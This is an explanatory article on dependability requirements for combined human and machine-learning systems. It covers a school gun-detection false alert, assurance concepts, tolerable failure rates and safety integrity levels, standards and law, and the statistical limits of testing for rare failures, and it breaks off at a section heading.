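# Dependability requirements for systems that combine people and machine learning

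## What dependability means when people and machine learning work together

Dependability requirements state how often and how badly a system may fail, and what grounds people must have for believing it will stay within those limits. Engineers developed the idea for computers in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, where a failure can kill. Many newer systems use a component trained on data for part of a task and leave the rest to people. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, or a driver watches a car steer itself. When such a system hurts someone, the harm comes from the combination of person and software, so the requirements have to cover that combination as well. These requirements are harder to state than a figure for the model's accuracy, and much harder to check.

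An incident at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025 shows the difference. The county's schools use Omnilert, a commercial program that searches footage from thousands of security cameras for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in a central safety office validate or cancel each alert and call the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive the alerts only for awareness. At 7:04 that evening the program raised an alert about a 16-year-old student holding a bag of chips. By 7:06 three reviewers had looked at the alert and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the same alert to the officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because school hours were over. The first police officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious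 person with a weapon, and police drew their guns on the student.

The principal did not know about the cancellation. The state's inspector general for education found that the alert had gone to fifteen people, the Baltimore Banner reported. The principal had opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. On a phone, that view could hide the later text that cancelled the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

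School officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended, and they had a point. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required the police. False alarms were routine, and the review step existed to catch them. The reviewers did their job within two minutes, but the student still faced drawn guns.

A little arithmetic shows how far the model's accuracy is from settling the matter. Let F be the number of false alerts in a year, v the share of them that reviewers wrongly validate, and b the share of cancelled alerts that somebody passes to the police anyway. Then

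wrongful police calls per year = F × [v + (1 − v) × b]

The accuracy of the model enters only through F. Take some invented figures: 1,000 false alerts, of which reviewers wrongly validate 1 in 200, while 1 in 100 of the cancelled ones leaks through. That gives about 15 wrongful calls a year, 5 from bad reviews and 10 from leaks. A better model that halves the false alerts brings the total to about 7.5. Closing the leak, with the old model left in place, brings it to 5. (The formula also flatters the situation, since v and b may well change when F does, and it leaves out the opposite failure, a real gun that the program misses.)

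### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers have a settled vocabulary for analysing such an event. The standard statement of it is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which completed an effort that two professional bodies had begun in 1980. The paper defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" excludes systems that have so far avoided failure only by luck. The paper also gives an alternative definition that works as a test, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable.

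Dependability covers availability (the system is ready when someone needs it), safety (it has no catastrophic consequences for users or surroundings), integrity, maintainability and reliability. Reliability, when quantified, is the probability that a system does what is required of it over a stated time or number of demands, under stated conditions. These properties can conflict. For example, switching off a gun detector prevents it from mistaking a bag of chips for a gun and sending police, but also makes it unavailable.

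In this vocabulary, a failure is a departure from correct service that is visible from outside. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error, which can lie dormant until circumstances activate it. Which term applies depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When a component delivers a wrong output, the component has failed, but the larger system only contains an error, which something may still catch. At 7:04 the camera program had failed, but the school's safety arrangement had not; it contained an error, the false report of a gun. The reviewers corrected that error in the safety office, but an uncorrected copy remained active on the principal's phone. On this reading, the most important fault was in the notification design, which sent unreviewed alerts to people who had no part in judging them. That fault had presumably lain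 dormant through many earlier alerts.

Avizienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for, not by its written specification. A service can comply with every line of its specification and still be unacceptable. The fault is then in the specification, and people may discover it only from the consequences. This matters more for learned components because they often have no specification to comply with, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*.

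The remaining terms come from Bloomfield and Rushby. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, such as armed officers approaching a student they believe has a gun. Assurance is the process of justifying a claim that failures will stay below a stated bound. It differs from improvement, because a developer can make a model much better and still have no rational basis for saying how rarely it will fail. An assurance case organizes the justification as a hierarchy, with evidence supporting small claims and an argument leading from these to one claim at the top. For the Baltimore cameras, the top claim might limit the number of wrongful police calls per year. One claim beneath it would be that nobody acts on a cancelled alert, and the evidence would have to include the training of everyone who receives alerts. The Baltimore Banner reported that the inspector general's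 office heard that administrators had received such training in person but could not verify it, because nobody produced attendance logs. The training may have taken place, but an assurance case could not use it as evidence without verification.

Any claim of dependability holds only within stated operating conditions, the range of situations for which engineers have designed and assured the system. The car industry calls this range the operational design domain. A car assured for motorways but not for city streets needs a dependable way to recognise that it has left the motorway. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a safety case succeeds only if the system continues to work in surroundings like those its designers considered. Procedures also have operating conditions. At Kenwood, the officer assigned to the school passed the report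 to a precinct in the evening, and the police department later undertook to remind these officers of the after-hours procedure.

### Four states and three strategies

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system as moving among four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A fault takes the system from OK to error. Something may then detect the error and return the system to OK. If nothing does, the error can reach the outside world, either as a safe failure (a defective train comes to a halt) or as an unsafe one (the train crashes). The system can recover from both, but recovering from a crash is far more costly. The railway takes a halted train out of service, while after a crash it may have to revise its signalling.

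Three strategies act on these transitions. Fault avoidance means designing and checking the system so rigorously that few or no faults remain, to keep it from entering the error state. Fault tolerance means expecting errors and trying to correct them before they become failures. Failure management means steering uncorrected errors towards safe failure, and is paired with resilience, the capacity to recover and adapt after an unsafe failure.

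Makers of aircraft control systems rely chiefly on fault avoidance, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this cannot be the main strategy for machine learning. Fault avoidance requires knowing why a design works in all circumstances. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can gain that knowledge by reading them. Others seek assurance for the learned component itself, through careful training, analysis and testing, and Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. If they are right about the present state of knowledge, dependability must come mostly from fault tolerance, in which either a person or a separate mechanism called a guard checks the component's output during operation and can block or replace it.

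Fault tolerance works only if somebody has defined the safety requirements well enough for the guard or the person to recognise an error. Failure management needs a safe state that the system can move to. A train can stop, but a gun detector has no real equivalent, because silence may leave a gunman unreported and an alarm may bring armed officers to a child. When neither output is harmless, safety depends almost entirely on catching the error in time. Resilience suits cases where society can bear some failures while it learns, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not think it applies directly where a failure would be irreversible.

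### When every part works and the system fails

Many serious accidents are system failures, in which parts that each behave as specified interact in a way that nobody foresaw, as opposed to the component failures discussed so far. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples of system failures include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, and some of their examples began with a component fault that then escalated. Kenwood also began with a component failure, but the reviewers had already dealt with it, and the harm came from how a text message, a phone screen and a chain of calls interacted.

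Aviation offers some evidence of how much this matters. In a companion paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that did not deal with the hazards. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the consequences of a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. This record applies only partly to machine learning, because learned components lack the checking that makes aircraft components so good. Bloomfield and Rushby say that current AI is unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure. A deployment that contains it is therefore exposed to both component failures and inadequate requirements.

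System failures often happen because somebody defined the system too narrowly, as only the equipment or the algorithm. In the 1989 crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 at Kegworth, a fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew earlier versions of the 737, in which the cabin air came from the right engine, so they inferred from the smoke that the right engine was at fault and shut it down. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died. Several instruments had correctly indicated a fault in the left engine throughout. An analysis of the engines and instruments alone would have found a broken blade and working gauges, but it would have missed the pilots' outdated understanding of the aircraft, which turned the engine fault into a disaster.

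Drawing the boundary more widely is practical, and it reveals hazards. Engineers who analyse hazards go through a design with prompts such as "what if this output is late, wrong or absent?" Asking what happens if the cancellation message in Baltimore is absent leads quickly to the case of a principal who never sees it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied a similar method to a prescription-drug monitoring system and a face recognition system in criminal justice. They found previously unrecognised hazards in both that arose from the people and institutions around the software.

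The boundary cannot include all of society, so a workable rule is to include everyone who can turn an error into harm or prevent that harm, together with the procedures they are supposed to follow. The choice of boundary also affects the remedy. The school system promised retraining and reminders, treating the principal's call as a lapse by someone outside a sound system. The inspector general also recommended training, but added two measures that change the system: a review of how many people receive alerts, and use of the Omnilert app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. One could class the principal's call as an external fault under Avizienis and colleagues' definitions. But they hold that an external fault does damage only where the system already contains a vulnerability, so the notification design needs scrutiny whether or not the principal counts as part of the system.

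### What the person is there to do

"A human in the loop" can mean several jobs. The National Academies describe a range from passive user, such as a passenger, to controller, such as a pilot, and each position can lead to harm in its own ways. Three roles matter most for systems with a learned component. An operator runs the system, sets its task and works its controls. A human reviewer checks an output before it takes effect. A human supervisor watches a system act and may step in.

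Reviewers and supervisors differ in what happens when they do nothing. The output waits for a distracted reviewer, but the system carries on without a distracted supervisor, who has only as long to step in as the situation allows. On a road, that may be a second or two. A design can blur the two roles unintentionally. The Baltimore safety staff were supposed to be reviewers, since no alert was to reach the police without their approval. But the alert went to other people at the same time, so the staff were responding to a message that was already out, which put them much closer to the supervisor's position.

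Human review can also be less reliable than it appears. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) distinguishes between making a judgement with advice from an AI system and ruling on something the system has produced. Tan also notes that a record of someone accepting an item does not by itself establish that the item is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who work with automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. This is called automation bias, though the term is most often used more narrowly to mean accepting an automated output, or the lack of one, in place of one's own check. Dependability calculations should therefore include the reviewer's failure rate as well as the model's.

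### Five questions for any deployment

The same five questions can be put to a driverless taxi, a breast-screening programme or a language model that operates software.

1. What failure rate is required? The answer needs a unit (failures per hour, per mile or per demand) and a definition of failure that refers to the whole system. Engineers derive the number from the severity of the harm and from what society will tolerate.
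2. What evidence shows that the system meets it? Test results count only for the operating conditions in which someone obtained them, and a very low rate may be beyond the reach of testing altogether.
3. What catches the learned component's errors? It may be a guard, a second model, a person or nothing, and whatever it is can fail as well, possibly for the same reason as the component.
4. Can the person do the job assigned? This depends on the time, information and authority that the person has, and on whether anyone can stay alert for an event that almost never comes.
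5. Does the organisation notice failures and learn from them? The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has argued that people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation, one that runs hazardous technology with very few serious accidents.

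## How engineers decide what failure rate is acceptable

Engineers arrive at a required failure rate through a series of decisions, only some of which are technical. They list the ways a system could lead to harm and grade each one by severity. They then match each grade with a frequency that society will tolerate, which gives a target for the whole system, and divide that target among the parts.

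### From a list of hazards to a target

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding prompts for AI to the usual ones for finding hazards, such as what happens if the output is a lie, is biased or is offensive. Designers try to remove each hazard they find, and if they cannot, they add something to limit it. To prevent a fire, for example, they first remove fuel and sources of ignition. If that is not enough, they install a suppression system, and its possible failure becomes a new hazard. They repeat this process until the design stops changing.

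Engineers next classify failures by severity. The US guidance for airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The three middle classes all include effects on the crew, from a slight increase in workload to a workload so heavy that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately. A failure that leaves people unable to cope is therefore severe even if it doesn't directly injure anyone.

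Each class of failure then gets a tolerable frequency. Major failures must be "remote", which means that none is expected in the life of any one aircraft, though several may occur across a number of aircraft. Hazardous failures must be "extremely remote", which allows a few over the life of all aircraft of a type. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which means that not even one is expected in the life of the whole fleet. The customary limits per flight hour are 10⁻⁵ for major failures, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures and 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion hours, for catastrophic failures.

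No calculation can show that these frequencies are right. Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerability a social and political matter that depends on who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, to set out its reasoning in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Tolerance also varies with the technology and over time. People seem to accept death by car more readily than death by train or aircraft, and the National Academies observe that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than any airline passenger would today. They also observe that setting the limit on risk too low can hold back innovation and setting it too high can lead to deaths.

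### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Bloomfield and Rushby derive the airliner figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour from the total flying time of a fleet. All the aircraft of one modern type make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, for a total of between 1.5 × 10⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁹ hours. A failure that is not expected to occur in 1.5 billion hours must have a rate below about one in 1.5 billion hours, or roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour.

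The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour is only an order of magnitude. At exactly that rate, a fleet that flies 1.5 billion hours would have 1.5 such failures on average and about a 22% chance of having none. A fleet that flies a tenth as much would have about an 86% chance of having none.

An older derivation gives the same number. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. It seemed reasonable to ask new designs to do no worse, so the limit for all systems together was set at 10⁻⁷ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness divides this limit among the failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. If a large aircraft has 100 of them, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

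People who quote the 10⁻⁹ limit often leave out that it applies to one failure condition, and that the limit for all the aircraft's systems together is a hundred times looser. If all 100 conditions were exactly at their limits, a fleet flying 1.5 billion hours would have 150 fatal accidents. The scheme therefore depends on most conditions staying well below their limits.

In aviation, numerical probabilities supplement engineering judgement. The FAA introduced them for that purpose in 1982, and its current guidance keeps them in that role. Designers must also assume that any single element can fail during any flight, however improbable the failure, and must ensure that the result is not catastrophic. The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent. Two neural networks trained on similar data may misread the same scene for the same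 reason, so their errors would count as a single failure unless the designer could show that they were independent.

### A target for cars

About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents at a little over 10 per billion miles. Self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers, so one might set their target at no more than one death per billion miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion miles takes about 33 million hours, so the target is 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to 10⁻⁷. At the same speed, this rounding loosens the target to 3.3 deaths per billion miles, which is only three or four times better than today.

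Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept even the tenfold improvement. They quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said ten to one is "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Diess thought 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster. On that view, a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers is plausible. This equals about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a range that includes the airliner figure.

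However, the car target resembles the aviation target partly because both are expressed per hour. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, Americans drive for over 100 billion hours a year, around a hundred times the lifetime hours of a large airliner fleet. A death rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would still mean about 100 deaths a year. Applied literally, the airliner rule that not even one death should be anticipated would require a rate of about 10⁻¹¹ per hour for just one year of US driving. Engineers set the car target by comparison with human drivers, whereas they set the airliner target with the intention that the event should not happen at all. Exposure also matters for software, so Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks from everyday AI may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale.

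### Safety integrity levels

Many other industries take their targets from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel rises too high, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The National Academies suggest traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4.

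The unit depends on how often something calls on the function. In low demand mode this happens no more than once a year. A household smoke alarm is a typical case: it senses constantly, but most years there is no fire. The measure is then the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. In high demand mode the calls come more than once a year, and in continuous mode the function keeps the equipment safe all the time. For both of these the measure is dangerous failures per hour. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the bands from the standard's own tables:

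| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | at least 10⁻⁹, below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | at least 10⁻⁴, below 10⁻³ | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | at least 10⁻³, below 10⁻² | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | at least 10⁻², below 10⁻¹ | at least 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ |

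Secondary accounts do not always match these bands. HSE guidance puts the low-demand limit for SIL 4 at 10⁻⁶, ten times lower than the standard does. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the bands from a different part of the standard, and its figures match the table.

The two columns describe nearly the same rate of dangerous failure for a function that faces one demand a year. If that function fails on one demand in 100,000, it will fail dangerously about 10⁻⁵ times a year. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10⁴, so this is about 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour.

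In low demand mode the required level follows from a short formula, which Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces from the standard's publisher:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the pressure control on a chemical vessel fails once in 10 years, and an explosion is tolerable at most once in 20,000 years. The safety function may then fail on at most 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005 of demands, which calls for SIL 3. This calculation is valid only if the control and the safety function fail independently. If a power cut disables both, the real hazard rate is higher than calculated.

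Now suppose that an operator has to close the valve by hand when an alarm sounds. HSE counts the operator as part of the safety system, and assumes in its guidance that even in a well-designed system an operator fails to take the correct action on 1 demand in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, 1 in 100 may be achievable. The vessel would therefore explode once in 100 years, or at best once in 1,000. By this reckoning, a person acting alone can reach SIL 1 at most, even before counting alarm failures.

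Under the same guidance, designers may not claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a control system that was not built to safety standards. The same limit would presumably apply to a learned component in that role, however well it had performed in tests.

Omron notes that IEC 61508 does not specify which level a particular application needs. Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), illustrates several methods for determining the level, and the choice of method depends on the industry and the circumstances. The table only converts a tolerable risk into a level of rigour, so someone must first decide what risk is tolerable.

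### Can a target be divided among parts?

Once a whole system has a target failure rate, its designers divide it among the sensors, software, people and communication links. Bloomfield and Rushby call this allowance a risk budget, and point out that mundane failures use up part of it, leaving less for the model. For example, an AI service needs machinery to distribute its updates, and a faulty update can disable many customers' systems at once, as happened with the security company CrowdStrike.

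The sociologist Charles Perrow and the engineer Nancy Leveson have given reasons to distrust estimates based on the failure rates of individual parts. Perrow calls system failures "normal accidents". They are most likely where the parts are tightly coupled, so that one event quickly sets off the next, and where the parts can interact in too many ways to follow. A table of failure rates for parts does not account for such accidents. To address this, Leveson developed a different method of hazard analysis, System Theoretic Process Analysis, which covers the people and institutions around the equipment as well as the equipment itself.

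Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this and recommend new methods of hazard analysis for AI, but they still concentrate on component failures because current AI is a significant source of them. Aviation had a similar debate. In 1998, a working group advising the FAA raised the concern that existing techniques might not adequately cover highly integrated electronic systems. The agency kept its numerical targets and added development assurance, a planned effort to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation.

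The objection weakens the shares assigned to each component more than the overall target. For the Baltimore gun detector, a limit on wrongful police calls would cover every such call, whether a component failed or a message did not get through. Nobody could have found the true rate by adding up figures for the camera software, the reviewers and the phones, because the calls also depended on how these worked together. Shares help engineers decide where to spend effort, but adding them up is likely to underestimate the total failure rate unless someone has separately looked for harmful interactions.

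### Four criteria and one hospital

People who agree on all of this method can still disagree widely about what failure rate is acceptable, as the example of a hypothetical hospital shows.

A hospital's emergency department sees 100,000 patients a year, and 2,000 of them have a condition that could kill or disable them if treatment is delayed. Experienced triage nurses mistakenly send 100 of these 2,000 to the waiting room. One such miss in ten ends in death or lasting injury, so the department has 10 serious harms a year, or 1 per 10,000 visits. The hospital then buys a tool that ranks patients by urgency. Nurses using the tool miss 60 patients, which means 6 serious harms. Ten of those 60 are visibly struggling to breathe, and nurses working without the tool had never missed such a patient. Nobody had entered this symptom in the form, so the tool ranked these patients low and busy nurses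 followed the ranking.

One criterion is that a system must do at least as well as a competent human. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, requires safety at least equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers. Engineers use a related criterion for replacing one system with another, called GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent". A draft safety standard from BSI, the British standards body, has an annex on it. The hospital's tool, with 60 misses against the average nurse's 100, passes easily. The difficulty is deciding which human to compare it with. If the department's best nurses would miss only 40, the tool is better than the average nurse but worse than a very good one. Cars raise the same problem, because the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers.

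Diess's position is that a machine should be better than people by some multiple. In its favour, people seem to resent harm from a machine more than the same harm from a person, and a wide margin also protects against errors in the estimates. If the hospital demands a tenfold improvement, the tool may miss only 10 patients, so it fails. Rejecting it then allows 4 serious harms a year that it would have prevented. That might be justified if the estimate of 60 missed patients came from a small trial and the true number could be 120. It is much harder to justify once the estimate is secure.

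**As low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP) is the British approach. A risk above an upper limit is intolerable whatever the benefit, and a risk below a lower limit needs no further work. Between the two, whoever runs the system must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose the hospital's upper limit is 1 serious harm per 10,000 visits, which is the rate for nurses alone, and its lower limit is 1 in a million. The tool's rate of 6 per 100,000 is between them, so the hospital has to look for improvements. A second nurse could recheck everyone in the waiting room after half an hour and catch half the misses in time. This would cost £600,000 a year and prevent 3 serious harms, or £200,000 each. If the hospital values preventing one at £2 million, it must pay for the recheck. Having a doctor examine every patient on arrival would cost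 another £40 million a year and prevent 2 of the remaining 3 harms. That is £20 million each, ten times the value, so the hospital can probably decline.

ALARP brings out the value of the recheck, which the comparison with nurses missed. Nurses working alone with the recheck would miss 50 patients and cause 5 serious harms, which is better than the tool without the recheck. A hospital that asked only whether the tool beat its nurses would have bought the tool without adding the recheck. But ALARP needs a price for a serious injury and an honest list of alternatives, and the organisation that has to pay for the improvements usually supplies both. Bloomfield and Rushby would also apply ALARP over time, with a system starting at a tolerable level of risk and successful operation then lowering the estimated risk further.

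**No new kinds of harm.** Under this criterion, a good average does not excuse a failure that no competent person would have committed. The tool fails this test because it misses ten patients who are struggling to breathe. Rejecting the tool for this reason would spare those ten but bring back 50 ordinary misses, so a net 4 more people a year would die or suffer lasting injury. The criterion works better as a requirement separate from the average rate. The hospital could order staff to send anyone with laboured breathing straight in, whatever the ranking. If staff follow the order, the misses fall to 50, and none is of the new kind. Aviation rules similarly limit the average failure rate and also require that no single failure be catastrophic.

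ALARP seems the most useful of the four criteria here, because it is the only one that required the hospital to look for something better than its existing tool. Under ALARP, the hospital could still have overlooked the breathless patients, since they are few and the total was falling, so a hospital would do well to add the fourth criterion as a separate rule. None of the four works if only misses are counted. A tool could eliminate misses by marking everybody urgent, but the truly urgent patients would then wait longer, so the count must also include people harmed by the delay.

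### What current standards and law require

Standards bodies have begun to address learned components specifically, but very few of the documents a developer might consult set a required failure rate.

| Document | Subject | Does it impose a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety functions in many industries | Yes, a band for each SIL |
| FAA's guidance on system design | Airliner systems | Yes, by severity, with judgement alongside |
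| DO-178C | Software in aircraft | No |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles that work as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities | No; the developer sets the criterion |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | No |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions generally | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | High-risk AI systems | No; the provider sets thresholds |

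DO-178C, the aviation software standard, grades software by how serious its failure would be and requires more rigorous development for the higher grades. But it warns, as Daniels and Tudor report, that developing software to a given grade does not imply a failure rate for that software. IEC 61508, by contrast, accepts statistical evidence about software. The two standards therefore disagree about whether software has a failure rate in the sense that a valve does, and the same disagreement applies to learned components.

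ISO 21448 fits machine learning more closely than the older standards do. IEC 61508 covers functional safety, which deals mainly with things that break or malfunction. ISO 21448 covers situations that exceed a system's abilities without anything breaking, as when a neural network fails to recognise an overturned lorry. It also covers foreseeable misuse. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on both approaches for AI in vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes the properties and difficulties of AI in safety functions across industries, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification that would contain them, was still a draft when the National Academies reported on it in 2025.

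Aviation regulators have moved cautiously. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and it keeps the existing safety targets for the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap from the same year is a plan for developing assurance methods. A machine-learned component in an airliner must therefore meet a target at least as strict as the one for the part it replaces.

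Medicine often takes a different approach, in which software gives advice and the practitioner remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies consider this generally inconsistent with engineering practice for safety-critical systems, where developers should show compliance before deployment without relying on a person to step in. They also find that government guidance on AI so far is not enough by itself to meet the stringent requirements of such systems.

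The EU AI Act is a law that applies across industries. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it set beforehand. Article 14 requires human oversight. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the invented hospital's supplier would have to comply.

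These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Even then, the supplier will choose its own threshold, and the figure it must declare will describe the tool's accuracy. How many patients come to harm each year, here 6, also depends on the nurses, the form and the waiting room, none of which the supplier controls.

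## What testing can and cannot prove about rare failures

Engineers can check whether a system meets a modest requirement, such as no more than one failure in a thousand demands, by running it many times and counting the failures. Testing for the failure rates that aviation requires would take longer than recorded history, so engineers there rely heavily on what they know about the design. They have much less of that knowledge for machine learning systems.

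### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p, and one test has no influence on the next. The system passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p must make a lucky run unlikely. A system that fails with probability p should have at most a 1 − C chance of passing every test. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

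n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence the numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p, so the number of tests needed is about three divided by the failure probability. The same rule works for a failure rate per hour, with hours in place of tests.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Testing without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻³ per demand | 2,995 demands |
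| Below 10⁻⁴ per demand | 29,956 demands |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the tests without a failure. It does not mean that the system tested has a 95% chance of meeting the bound. If a regulator ran the 2,995 tests on 100 systems that all failed once in 1,000 demands, about five of them would pass.

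A short trial can easily miss a rare failure. The invented hospital's triage tool missed a breathless patient once in 10,000 visits. A trial of 3,000 visits would have had a 74% chance of including no such failure.

The formula also assumes that no test fails. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. But developers who see a failure usually want to fix its cause, and the fix changes the system. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make the software. The only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long run without failures.

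### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Two pairs of researchers showed in the same year, in different ways, that testing alone cannot support the reliability claims made for aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long the testing would take. They considered software allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10¹⁰ hours before a failure. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

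Debugging does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment on six programs, in which the failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend to the rate that aircraft need. To reach that rate, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs from one program, and the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first. In a study of large IBM programs that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused trouble only once in 5,000 years of running.

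Running tests faster than a system normally operates helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that acts only once a month. Flight controls act ten times a second or more, so testers cannot speed up their tests in this way. Some learned components are more like the monthly system. Testers could run a model that reads stored scans on a clinic's yearly workload in hours, if they already had the right answers to check it against.

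Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should expect after a system has run for some time without failing. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with a prior, a spread of belief over the possible failure rates, and revises it as evidence comes in. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who at first finds every rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

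t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has a one in two chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is 1 in 11. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours, an observer would need to have seen 19,000 failure-free hours.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also work out what an observer would have to believe beforehand for a short test to be enough. In their example, the system must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and the test covers only 1,000. One prior that leads to this conclusion gives the system a 46% chance before the test. The test raises that to 50%, so almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior.

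Neither calculation sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers random testing feasible down to about 10⁻⁴, and notes that engineers have used it to assess a nuclear reactor's protection system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected that readers of their earlier paper had attributed such fixed limits to them. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. Cheaper computers have since made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts about these tests are whether the simulation is accurate and whether the automatic check of each answer is correct.

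### What knowledge of the design adds

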